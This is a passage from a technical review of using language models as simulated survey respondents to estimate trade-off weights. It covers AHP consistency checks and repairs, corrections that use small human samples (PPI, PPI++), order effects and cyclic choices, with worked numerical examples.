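| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% | 5 |
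| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% | 1 |

The typical error was $8 to $18 for a flight, $38 to $142 for a month's rent and $104 to $247 for a night in a hotel.

The hotel figures are high partly because of the design. The hotel questions used only three rooms, rated from half a star to five stars, each offered at $100, $550 and $1,000. Three values therefore had to fit 23 questions, whereas for flights 19 values had to fit 38. But the valuation check, which needs no fitting, also gave the worst results for hotels. In 17% to 75% of hotel comparisons, depending on the model, the discrepancy was clearly at least a quarter of the average price. For flights and flats, the share was at most 11%.

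Large discrepancies did not always change which offer ranked higher. Claude Opus 4.8 had no reversals in 12 hotel comparisons but five in 18 flight comparisons, probably because the flights were closer in overall appeal.

Qwen had the largest error on hotels but failed the fewest checks, probably because its answers to the same question varied more. This variation makes a discrepancy harder to establish, so a low failure rate can be a sign of noisy answers.

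Models did worse on the path check when comparisons were split into smaller steps. Ford and colleagues took four simple changes, such as a larger flat or a shorter flight, and divided each into up to 16 steps. GPT-5.5's average discrepancy grew from 5.8% of the price with two steps to 11.6% with 16, and GPT-OSS 120B's grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. A model that rounds every small difference up to a convenient amount would produce this pattern, although four examples are too few to establish a general rule.

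Asking the same questions more often does not solve the problem, because each answer has three parts:

answer = amount implied by the best-fitting values + persistent discrepancy + random error

Averaging reduces only the random error. In the flight example, suppose repeated answers to the direct question have a standard deviation of $40. Averaging 15 answers reduces the random error to about $10, and averaging 1,500 reduces it to about $1. The $60 gap between the direct answer and the separate valuations stays the same but becomes easier to detect.

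Ford and colleagues had no human answers, so they could not tell which type of question came closer to what people would pay. They note that people's stated willingness to pay depends on how a question is framed, and suggest asking people the same questions. A model that passed both checks could still be wrong about the user. For example, its answers would agree with each other even if it valued every flight at twice what the user would pay.

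### Weights from importance ratios

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, respondents give ratios instead of dollar amounts. They compare two criteria at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equally important, 3 slightly more important, 5 clearly more important and 9 extremely more important. AHP is common in public planning. In *Advancing the service-oriented transition of smart cities* (2026), for example, 20 experts used it to weight indicators of the quality of a city's approval services.

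Suppose a council compares road schemes on safety, cost and noise. A respondent rates safety 3 times as important as cost, and cost 3 times as important as noise. To be consistent, the respondent should then rate safety 9 times as important as noise. If so, the weights are in the proportions 9 to 3 to 1, or 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 when scaled to sum to 1.

If the respondent answers 3 instead, the three answers conflict. The analyst puts them in a matrix, where each number is the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's. Saaty's method takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. With three criteria, the analyst can get the same weights by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product and scaling the results to add up to 1.

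| | Safety | Cost | Noise | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Noise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

These weights match none of the respondent's answers. Safety now counts 2.1 times as much as cost and 4.3 times as much as noise, although the respondent answered 3 for both comparisons.

The consistency ratio measures how badly the answers conflict:

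1. Multiply each number in the safety row by the weight of its column and add the results: 0.584 + 3 × 0.281 + 3 × 0.135 = 1.832.
2. Divide by the weight on safety, which gives 3.136 before rounding. The other rows give the same result. If the answers were consistent, it would be exactly 3, the number of criteria.
3. Divide the excess by the number of criteria minus one: 0.136 / 2 = 0.068.
4. Divide by 0.58, the average of this figure for random matrices of three criteria: 0.068 / 0.58 = 0.117.

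The usual limit is 0.1, so this matrix fails. If the third answer were 4, the ratio would be 0.06 and the matrix would pass, even though 4 is still far from 9.

The method also assumes that the words on the scale stand for particular ratios. If "slightly more important" meant 1.5 times instead of 3, the consistent answers would give weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, and the consistency ratio would still be zero. Like the hospital weights, importance weights become trade-off weights only after someone decides how many points a dollar or a decibel is worth.

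### Matrices made by models and by experts

Comparing ten criteria in pairs takes 45 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of busy experts. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) therefore had one model simulate a panel of experts and weight ten criteria for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used in security training.

Matrices made by models often fail the consistency test. In *CritLens* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce 117 matrices for 20 decisions on subjects such as travel, health and finance, and 67 (57%) passed. In *Doc2AHP* (2026), the same researchers gave models about 20 documents on choosing a family hotel. GPT-5.2 passed 89% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, passed 71% of the time. A model's pass rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the set-up.

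People often fail too. In *Development and validation of a digital learning resource quality evaluation framework*, only 15 of 26 experts passed. To build the LEGAL-AHP benchmark, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had ten pairs of law students apply the method to legal questions. Each pair annotated two sets of questions, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 20 annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent.

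Han and colleagues print one of the students' matrices, which has a consistency ratio of about 0.16. The students rated the first criterion 5 times as important as the second, the second 5 times as important as the third, and the first 7 times as important as the third. The first two answers imply that the first criterion is 25 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at 9, and even a 9 would have failed, with a consistency ratio of 0.101. A respondent can therefore fail because the consistent answer is not on the scale.

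LEGAL-AHP compares models with people on their criteria and final decisions, but not on their weights. Final decisions are a poor substitute for weights, because the version of GPT-4o-mini that agreed more often with the students' decisions was less likely to use their criteria. It matched their decisions 80% of the time when a single prompt described the whole method, and 61% when it worked through the steps one by one. But the step-by-step version produced the criteria closest to the students' on 40 of 75 questions, compared with 13 for the single prompt. The questions, such as whether "Salt" is a generic name for a package of salt, also have correct legal answers, so they do not test how people trade one good for another.

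*Large language models as virtual experts?* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights that six models and ten regional experts gave to 14 criteria for choosing the site of a solar power plant. With the best set-up, a model's weights correlated at 0.838 with the experts' consensus, which is close to how well experts typically agree with each other. The models gave too little weight to topography and too much to connections with roads, power lines and other infrastructure. A planner who used these weights would tend to favour well-connected sites on difficult terrain.

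The correlation is for the best of several models and prompts, so a planner who had no expert weights for choosing among them might do worse. As with the climate agreements, a high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the ratios are right. The same caution applies to a 2025 study that trained a model on documents about agricultural management, for which Wu and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.99 with expert assessments.

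### Repairing an inconsistent matrix

When experts failed the test in *Integrating Sustainability into Biologically Inspired Design*, the researchers phoned them and asked them to score the comparisons again until they passed. When a model fails, a program often changes its answers instead. The program in *CritLens* searches for a matrix that passes and stays close to the original. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) replaces an answer that is too far from the value implied by the other answers, and has the model repeat the comparisons if the matrix still fails. Its limit is 0.15, so the road example would pass unchanged.

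Changing any one of the three answers in that example would make the matrix perfectly consistent:

| Answer changed | Safety | Cost | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over noise, from 3 to 9 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Safety over cost, from 3 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Cost over noise, from 3 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three repaired matrices have a consistency ratio of zero, but the weight on cost ranges from 0.20 to 0.43. The original answers don't show which repair is right, because each differs by the same factor of 3 from the answer the other two imply. With more criteria, a program can sometimes find a single bad answer that conflicts with many others. But if a model underrates topography in every comparison, its answers agree with each other and the program has nothing to repair. Reversing every answer in a matrix makes the least important criterion the most important but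 leaves the consistency ratio unchanged.

In *Doc2AHP*, Wu and colleagues warn that purely numerical repairs to inconsistent comparisons can distort what experts meant. Their program combines comparisons from several simulated experts and finds the consistent weights that fit them most closely. A "leader" language model can impose conditions, such as that safety must count at least three times as much as cost. These conditions keep the weights in line with the leader's opinion, but not necessarily with a human expert's.

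With this program, every matrix passed, even those from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's average consistency ratio was 0.014, lower than GPT-5.2's 0.033 with the same program, but this is not good evidence that Llama knows more about what families want from a hotel. In *CritLens*, repair raised the pass rate from 57% to 100% and cut the average ratio from 0.105 to 0.007. The highest ratio after repair was 0.037, so the program seems to have changed answers more than the test required. The experiment did not compare the repaired weights with people's.

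Repair can still help when inconsistencies come from random slips, because combining several answers reduces the effect of any one mistake. When *Doc2AHP* ranked family hotels without the consistency step, its score for the top five fell from 0.993 to 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference ranking. This is a small difference on a single task, and the score measures only the ranking, not the weights.

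No weights can preserve a cycle of contradictory answers, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out, so a program has to override at least one of them. A matrix can also be consistent without anyone having judged importance. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) calculates its comparisons from statistical distances in the data, which makes them consistent by design.

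Analysts can also discard inconsistent respondents, but this may change the weights too. When *digital learning resource quality evaluation framework* excluded its 11 inconsistent experts, the two least important main criteria swapped places and one weight differed by 35%. The excluded experts did not differ significantly from the others in field or seniority, so their backgrounds gave no reason to consider their priorities less valid.

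## Correcting model answers with a smaller human sample

Even after repairing a model's inconsistent answers, an analyst needs human answers to check whether the resulting weights match people's. Model respondents are meant to avoid the expense of collecting those answers. Several research groups have tried a compromise, mostly on consumer choices, in which people answer a small share of the questions, a model answers many more, and the analyst uses the human answers to correct the model's.

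### Training a model on earlier surveys

One early approach was to retrain the model on human answers. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, had about 300 Americans per survey choose between toothpastes, laptops or tablets at different prices. They put similar choices to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date. They then used the choices to calculate willingness to pay, a trade-off weight measured in dollars.

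Some of the model's valuations were plausible, such as those for laptop storage and memory, which were 64% to 90% of the human ones. Others were far off. People would pay $2.60 to $2.90 for fluoride in toothpaste, while the model's choices implied $8.20 to $9.30. The model valued a built-in laptop projector at $1,074, about three times the human figure. It also put a positive value on pancake-flavoured toothpaste, which people would accept only at a discount of about $7.

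Brand and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the 3,600 answers from one survey. Training on ordinary toothpastes turned the value of pancake flavour negative (−$2.40), and training on ordinary laptops brought the value of the projector close to the human value. But training on laptops made most valuations for tablets worse and reversed the sign for screen size. In an April 2026 revision, Brand and colleagues conclude that models should supplement human studies, not replace them.

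### Subtracting the gap

A statistical correction adjusts the estimate and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many weekly opening hours people would give up to shorten the average wait by a minute.

1. A model answers thousands of questions, and its choices imply a weight of 2.9 hours per minute.
2. People answer a random sample of the same questions, and their choices imply a weight of 2.0.
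3. On this shared sample alone, the model's choices imply 2.8, so the gap between model and people is 0.8.
4. Subtracting the gap from the model's overall weight gives 2.9 − 0.8 = 2.1.

The correction works even when the bias is large, because the bias raises both of the model's figures and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

The analyst can also do the same sum starting from the human figure. People's weight on the shared questions is 2.0, and the model's weight is 0.1 higher on the full set than on those questions, so the analyst adds 0.1 to get 2.1. Nearly all of the answer therefore comes from the human sample, with a small adjustment from the model for which questions happened to be in that sample. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this idea into a general method called prediction-powered inference.

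### When the correction saves human answers

The adjustment can add more noise than it removes. If the model has answered so many questions that its overall weight is almost exact, the standard error of the corrected weight depends on the shared sample:

corrected error² = human error² + model error² − 2 × correlation × human error × model error

The correlation is between the sampling errors of the two estimates, so it is high if samples that raise the human estimate also raise the model's. The table assumes that both estimates have a standard error of 0.30 on the shared sample.

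| Correlation | Human sample alone | Full correction | Best partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model. PPI++, a later version of the method, avoids this by applying only part of the adjustment. Here the best choice is to add a fifth of the 0.1, which gives 2.02. In practice the analyst has to estimate this fraction from the data, which is difficult with a small sample.

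The best partial correction reduces the number of human answers needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the model's answers and the human ones. For a simple average, such as the share of people who would buy a product, the correlation that matters is the one with individuals' answers. GPT-5.4's direct answers in the life-story survey had a correlation of 0.33, which would reduce the number needed by about 11%. Peng and colleagues' simulated people reached 0.20, which would reduce it by 4%. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave open-weight models hundreds of each person's answers from a long-running German household survey. The models reached 0.59 on other questions from that survey. That would reduce the number needed by about 35%, but only if the analyst already has such records for many people who were not asked the new question.

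Trade-off weights are harder to improve than averages. A weight estimated from human choices is uncertain because people's choices vary for reasons that the listed attributes don't capture, and a language model that sees only those attributes can't predict this variation. Its answers therefore add nothing to a large human sample if the choice model is right. A language model's answers can help if it knows something about the respondent, or if the choice model misses a real pattern, such as people ignoring side effects below some level of risk.

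A respondent's earlier choices seem to be the most useful information of this kind. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, tested four older models on an unpublished survey of 561 people in the UK. In one part, people chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, with different costs and emissions. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 77% of choices, compared with 33% for random guessing. Including previous choices improved accuracy most, while long prompts with more personal details could lower it. The researchers concluded that the models were not accurate enough for practical use. Someone who has picked a gas boiler five times will probably pick it again, so a model should also outperform a rule that predicts each person's usual choice.

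### Converting the model's choices into likely human choices

In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) train a small neural network on the questions that both people and the language model answered. The network predicts the person's choice from the attributes and the language model's choice. They then apply it to the questions that only the language model answered. If people agree with the language model 60% of the time on a certain kind of pair, each of its choices on such pairs counts as 0.6 of a choice for the option it chose and 0.4 for the other. Finally, they fit the usual choice model to these fractions. Even a language model that always chose the option people rejected would be useful, because the network would learn to reverse its answers.

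They tested this estimator on a 2020 survey in which 1,971 Americans chose between COVID-19 vaccines that differed in seven attributes, such as efficacy, side effects and country of origin. They treated the weights from the full survey as the truth, then tried to recover them from a few human answers and 1,000 GPT answers. The table shows how adding GPT-4o's direct answers to the human answers changed the average percentage error of the estimated weights, in percentage points.

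| Human answers | Mixing the two sets | PPI++ | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +13.1 | over +1,000 | −15.6 |
| 100 | +17.3 | +4.9 | −8.1 |
| 150 | +20.9 | +3.2 | −3.1 |
| 200 | +19.7 | +1.9 | −1.8 |

Treating GPT's answers as if people had given them made the estimates worse. GPT-4o's answers alone gave larger errors than those of the weaker GPT-3.5, and having the models reason first increased the errors further. Reasoning similarly worsened GPT-5.4's weights for life stories.

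The new estimator reduced the human data needed by 24.9% to 79.8%, and it also did better than the alternatives in a second study, on sports cars. But the vaccine test used tiny human samples, and most of the benefit had gone by 200 answers, which came from only 40 people making five choices each. Brand and colleagues' surveys had 3,600 answers each. With 50 human answers, the benefit was between 13 and 17 points for every GPT model, although the quality of the models' answers varied widely. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the neural network smoothing a very noisy human estimate rather than from information about vaccines in GPT's answers.

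Three of the same researchers helped develop a successor, described in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It also predicts human answers from the attributes and the model's output, but the output can include the model's written reasoning as well as its choice. It then uses the human answers again to correct the predictions' average error. Lu, Wang and colleagues prove that, with large samples, this is at least as precise as using the human answers alone if the questions people answer are chosen at random.

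In the vaccine survey, the new method halved the estimation error and needed less than a quarter of the human answers, even though the language model predicted only 54% of choices correctly and saw no information beyond the attributes. Lu and colleagues explain that a language model's output can still help by capturing complicated patterns in how people respond to the attributes. That would be consistent with a simple choice model missing some of them.

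### What the human sample has to represent

A correction learned from one group of people may be wrong for another. In the vaccine test, Wang, Zhang and Zhang excluded everyone who rejected every vaccine, because many public chatbots would not refuse vaccination. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the weights describe only people willing to take at least one vaccine. A health department trying to persuade people who refuse all vaccines would need answers from that group.

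The choice of shared questions matters as much as the choice of people. In the hospital example, the analyst could have multiplied the model's weight by 2.0 / 2.8 instead of subtracting 0.8. This gives almost the same answer, 2.07, because the model's weights on the shared questions and on the full set are close. But if the analyst applies the correction to a children's clinic, where the model's weight is 6.0, subtracting gives 5.2 and multiplying gives 4.3, and the analyst can't tell from the original sample which is better.

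The correction is also specific to one model and one prompt. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B to choose between a flight that cost $200 and took five hours and one that cost $350 and took two. Adding five blank lines to the prompt cut the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 92% to 59%. An analyst who measures the gap between model and human answers with one prompt layout and uses another for the remaining questions could subtract the wrong amount.

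Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, turn these concerns into a rule with three outcomes: trust the simulated answers, correct them or give up on them. The checks run from cheap to expensive:

- **Coverage:** the simulated people must resemble the target population. If reweighting them to match it leaves the information of less than 1% of the panel, the analyst gives up.
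- **Agreement between models:** different models must rank the groups in a similar order. A rank correlation below 0.5 means giving up.
- **Agreement with people:** in each group, human answers should rise and fall with the simulated ones. A one-point rise in the simulated answer should go with a rise of 0.5 to 1.5 points in the human answer.

The first two checks need no human answers to the survey, so they can only rule a panel out. Trusting a panel always requires the third check. Correcting the model's answers also requires a list of everyone invited to the survey, with their characteristics and whether they responded, because people who reply may differ from those who don't.

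Tigre and Souto tested their correction by hiding some of the human answers in existing surveys. When the chance of a missing answer depended only on recorded characteristics, the corrected purchase rate for groceries was off by at most 0.04 percentage points. When that chance depended on the answer itself, the error was 1.8 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 4% of the time. A survey about heat pumps would have this problem if people who dislike heat pumps ignored the invitation.

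The limits of 0.5 and 1.5 are rules of thumb, and Tigre and Souto don't apply them consistently. In their worked example, they give up on a group with a slope of 0.48, but in the grocery data they apply the correction with slopes of 0.21 to 0.28. The slope also doesn't reveal a constant error, because it stays at 1 even if every simulated answer is 20 points too high. The correction covers only averages. Tigre and Souto leave willingness-to-pay estimates for future work and don't promise more precision than a human sample alone gives.

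### Right on average and wrong for a group

Subtracting an average gap can make the estimate for a particular group worse. Tigre and Souto report the errors that an old model, Falcon-40B, made in estimating Americans' feelings towards the Democratic Party on a scale from 0 to 100. If the three groups were equally large, the average error would be −6.5, so the correction would add 6.5 to everyone's score.

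| Group | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −18.7 | −12.2 |
| Independents | −3.7 | +2.8 |
| Republicans | +3.0 | +9.5 |

The overall average is now right, but the error for Republicans has tripled. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which applying PPI++ to a whole population reduced the bias for white respondents by 45% but increased it for women by 59%.

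Trade-off weights can fail in the same way. In Brand and colleagues' laptop survey, women would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for a Microsoft laptop, while men would pay $50 less. After fine-tuning on an earlier survey that included each person's gender and income, GPT-3.5's answers implied that women would pay $57 more and men $45 more. A shop that relied on the model would miss that the brand attracts women but puts men off.

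Correcting each group separately would solve this, but needs enough people in every group. If a sample of 200 gives a standard error of 0.30, splitting it into eight equal groups raises the error in each group to about 0.85. Each attribute also needs its own correction. GPT-3.5's answers put roughly the same value on laptop memory as people's did but favored smaller screens, whereas people preferred larger ones, so a correction based on the memory gap would not fix the weight on screen size.

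### Comparing the model with a table of averages

An analyst who has human answers can use a much simpler predictor than a language model, such as a table of the most common answer among people of the same age, sex, education and so on. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with such a table. On ten questions about American social attitudes, the best language models only matched the table, and they did worse than standard statistical models trained on the same characteristics. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline built from human data.

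The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of that in a model's answers. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find which group most favoured a position, the answer was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases, and larger models were no better.

These were attitude questions, so the results don't show how well the models would estimate trade-off weights. The comparison also favours the table, which can only be built from human answers to the question being predicted and here draws on thousands of them. But an analyst correcting a model already has some of these answers, and the gap correction works with any predictor. If a table or a simple regression predicts people's choices as well as the language model does, the analyst can use it instead.

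## When these errors distort the weights and when they cancel

An analyst should know which errors change a model's weights before paying for human answers to correct those weights. The same error can leave a weight unchanged in one questionnaire and more than double it in another.

An invented example shows why. A respondent chooses between two options, one of which has more benefit but also costs more. The share of answers that go to this better, costlier option is:

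share = 0.5 + 0.1 × (2 × extra benefit − extra cost)

Each unit of benefit adds 20 percentage points to the share and each unit of cost takes away 10. The trade-off weight is 20 / 10, so a unit of benefit is worth two units of cost. An option with one more unit of benefit and two more units of cost therefore breaks even, winning half the time.

### Random answers and a constant pull towards the first option

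Suppose the respondent tosses a coin for 40% of the answers. Half of these go to each option, so the share becomes:

share = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.2 × benefit − 0.1 × cost) = 0.5 + 0.12 × benefit − 0.06 × cost

Both coefficients shrink by 40%, to 0.12 and 0.06, so their ratio is still 2. Abdel Haq and colleagues rely on ratios staying the same when they compare GPT-5.4's weights with those of people, who guess more often. Clayton and colleagues propose correcting conjoint experiments by dividing every AMCE by 1 − 2t. For the same reason, this makes the AMCEs larger but doesn't change their ratios.

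Random answers make the weight less precise. If they shrink the coefficients to 60% of their original size, the analyst needs about 2.8 times as many answers (1 / 0.6²) for the same margin of error. Some models give too few informative answers to estimate a weight at all. Reusens and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked language models to choose hotel rooms for a traveller. The researchers dropped four smaller models, partly because these tended to pick the first room whatever it offered and produced estimates implying that they preferred higher prices.

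Now suppose that 40% of the answers simply take the first option and the rest follow the original formula.

| Place of the better option | Constant | Per unit of benefit | Per unit of cost | Break-even cost of one unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 0.70 | +0.12 | −0.06 | 5.33 |
| Always second | 0.30 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −1.33 |
| First half the time | 0.50 | +0.12 | −0.06 | 2 |

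When the order is balanced, each option is first equally often, so both gain equally from the position and the weight is still 2. If the better option is always first, it is chosen more than half the time until its extra cost reaches 5.33, where 0.70 + 0.12 − 0.06 × 5.33 ≈ 0.5. If it is always second, the respondent appears to require compensation for accepting a benefit.

Dividing the two coefficients gives 2 in every row, but ignoring the constant in this way assumes that it comes only from the order. If the better option is always first, a constant of 0.70 could also come from another feature of that option, such as a reassuring name. Showing the options in both orders separates the two explanations.

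### What changes in a logit model

Most choice models use log-odds instead of shares, and with log-odds the errors cancel only approximately. Suppose the true log-odds of choosing an option are 2 × extra benefit − extra cost, so the weight is again 2. An analyst estimates the weight from two pairs of options, showing each pair equally often in both orders. The options in one pair differ only by one unit of benefit, and those in the other only by one unit of cost.

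| Error | Log-odds, benefit pair | Log-odds, cost pair | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.000 | −1.000 | 2.00 |
| 40% of answers are guesses | 0.987 | −0.569 | 1.73 |
| 40% of answers take the first option | 0.987 | −0.569 | 1.73 |
| Being first adds 1.5 to the log-odds, no order term | 1.365 | −0.623 | 2.19 |
| Being first adds 1.5 to the log-odds, with order term | 2.000 | −1.000 | 2.00 |

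Guessing lowers the weight because it shrinks large effects more than small ones. If 40% of answers are guesses, no option can win more than 80% of the time, so its log-odds can't exceed 1.39 however good it is. The distortion is small when the options are close. If the options in each pair differ by a quarter of a unit instead of a whole one, the weight is 1.98.

Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, prove a more general result. Suppose choices depend on the attributes only through a weighted sum, such as 2 × benefit − cost, but the analyst uses the wrong curve to turn that sum into a probability. With enough data, the estimated coefficients are still right up to a common multiplier, so their ratio is right. Random answers fit this description because they change the curve but not the sum.

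The result requires the average benefit among pairs with the same weighted sum to change linearly with that sum. Normally distributed attributes meet this condition, and *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives the same proportionality for them. The two pairs in the table do not meet it, which is why the weight moved to 1.73. Questionnaires that use a few fixed levels of each attribute may not meet it either. For ordinary linear regression, *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) gives a limit on how far off the estimates can be when the condition is not met.

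The break-even point is less affected by these errors than the coefficients are. At that point, the informative answers and the guesses both split evenly, so the total is 50% whatever the curve and however many guesses there are. Answers that simply take the first option also split evenly, as long as the order is balanced. An analyst can therefore locate the break-even point by asking about pairs on both sides of its expected position and finding where the majority changes.

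This works only if some answers near the break-even point still depend on the options. A model that always picks the first option when the two are close produces a 50% share over a whole range of costs. The data then show that the weight lies within that range, but not where.

### Order effects that differ between attributes

An order term corrects only for a constant order effect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* states this condition for its estimates of risk aversion, which are also ratios of two coefficients.

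Return to the formula for shares, and suppose that order decides 60% of the answers when two options differ only in benefit, but 20% when they differ only in cost. This might happen if the questionnaire describes benefits in vague words and costs in exact figures. The order is balanced, so neither option gains an advantage from its place. But the benefit coefficient falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and the cost coefficient only from 0.10 to 0.08:

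estimated weight = 2 × (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.2) = 1

A unit of benefit now seems to be worth one unit of cost instead of two. Asking more questions of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The analyst can detect the problem by comparing the two orders separately for each attribute:

| Pair | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
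| One more unit of benefit, same cost | 88% | 28% | 60 points | 58% |
| One more unit of cost, same benefit | 52% | 32% | 20 points | 42% |

The gap equals the share of answers that order decides. Dividing each coefficient by the share that order does not decide gives 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.20 for benefit and 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10 for cost, which restores the weight of 2. This correction fails if order sometimes favours the first option and sometimes the second, as when a model prefers the first of two good CVs but the second of two weak ones. The answers decided by order then partly cancel in the gap but still shrink the coefficients.

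Pairs that trade benefit against cost protect the weights from order bias better than pairs that differ in only one attribute. If a respondent considers one more unit of benefit worth two more units of cost, an option with both wins half the time when order is balanced, whether order decides 20% or 60% of the answers. Single-attribute pairs have no such point of indifference, because the respondent gives up nothing by choosing the better or cheaper option.

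*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with automated pairwise judgements, suggests that the assumption of a constant order effect can fail. The model it tested leaned slightly towards the second statement in one study and showed almost no lean in another, although swapping the order changed about 9% of its choices in both. This had a limited effect on the scores, which correlated at 0.982 between the two orders.

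Reusens and colleagues found larger changes in their hotel study. They estimated that GPT-4o would pay HK$116 more for a harbour view when the rooms appeared in one order, and HK$365 more when they swapped the rooms. Each estimate came from a logit model with a constant for order, so a uniform preference for one position can't explain the difference. It could come from an order effect that varies with the attributes, or from chance, since there were only 240 pairs and GPT-4o's response to the view was not statistically significant in the first order.

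The risk also exists in models that seem to have stable preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models usually ranked investments consistently. But changing an option's position could change how much they valued it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly they preferred one of the other two. A stable ranking is enough to pick the best of a few options, but a trade-off weight depends on how strong the preferences are.

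### Splitting choices into a ranking and a cycle

Circular choices cause a different problem. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, which splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part. It can take log-odds as input.

Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. These choices rank A first, B second and C third. But the sizes of the log-odds are inconsistent, because the first two imply that A should beat C by 2, not 0.2.

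1. Go round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, adding the log-odds: 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8. For consistent choices, the total would be zero.
2. Divide the total equally among the three comparisons, which gives 0.6 each. This is the cyclic part.
3. Subtract it from each comparison in the direction of the loop. A over B becomes 0.4, B over C becomes 0.4 and C over A becomes −0.8.

The remaining log-odds are consistent with scores of 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which least-squares regression would also give.

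The cyclic part doesn't affect these scores because each option gains as much from it as it loses. A gains 0.6 against B and loses 0.6 against C, and the same happens to the other two. But the cyclic part cancels only if all three pairs are compared equally often.

To see how this affects a weight, suppose that A, B and C cost the same, but A has two extra units of benefit, B has one and C has none. We know from the answers to other questions that each unit of cost lowers the log-odds by 0.2.

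| Comparisons used | Gap between A and C | Log-odds per unit of benefit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A with B, and B with C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| A with C only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The same respondent seems to value a unit of benefit at anywhere from 0.5 to 5 units of cost, depending on which pairs the analyst asked about. Asking about some pairs more often also changes the estimate. If the analyst counts A against C ten times as heavily as the others, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.29 and the estimated weight falls from 2 to about 0.7.

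Ford and colleagues' path check on dollar answers works the same way, and they point out that a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee consistent amounts.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to measure how far to trust the ranking. Here the squared log-odds add up to 2.04, and the cyclic part accounts for 1.08 of that, or 53%. A single score per option therefore fails to capture more than half of the total, even though the choices have a clear winner. Some of the cyclic part may be sampling error, so an analyst should first estimate how large it would be by chance.

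If the analyst asks about every pair, checking every group of three will find any inconsistency. If some pairs are missing, every group of three can be consistent while a longer loop is not. The choice of pairs can then even decide the winner. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) notes that any option can rank first if someone removes enough of the comparisons it loses.

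Jiang and colleagues observe that a large cyclic part can arise when one person judges by several criteria, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. The weight of 2 is then an average over the comparisons and may predict a particular choice badly. If the decision is between A and C, the direct comparison of 0.2 is better evidence of the respondent's choice than the fitted gap of 0.8.

### Errors that balancing leaves in place

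Balancing a questionnaire does not correct for a difference in values between people and a model. If people treat a unit of benefit as worth two units of cost and the model's answers treat it as worth three, a perfectly balanced questionnaire will return three. The hotel study suggests how large such differences can be. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4o's answers valued access to the hotel's club at about HK$1,411, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of travellers. The order changed GPT-4o's value by only about 9%.

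Wording explained part of the gap. The prompt mentioned the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, and leaving these out roughly halved the club's value in all three models. A longer description of the harbour view more than quadrupled the view's value for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and almost doubled it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Swapping the rooms can't reveal these effects, because the descriptions stay the same. An analyst can find them by rewording the questions, but detecting a difference in values requires a comparison with human answers, which the correction formula also needs.

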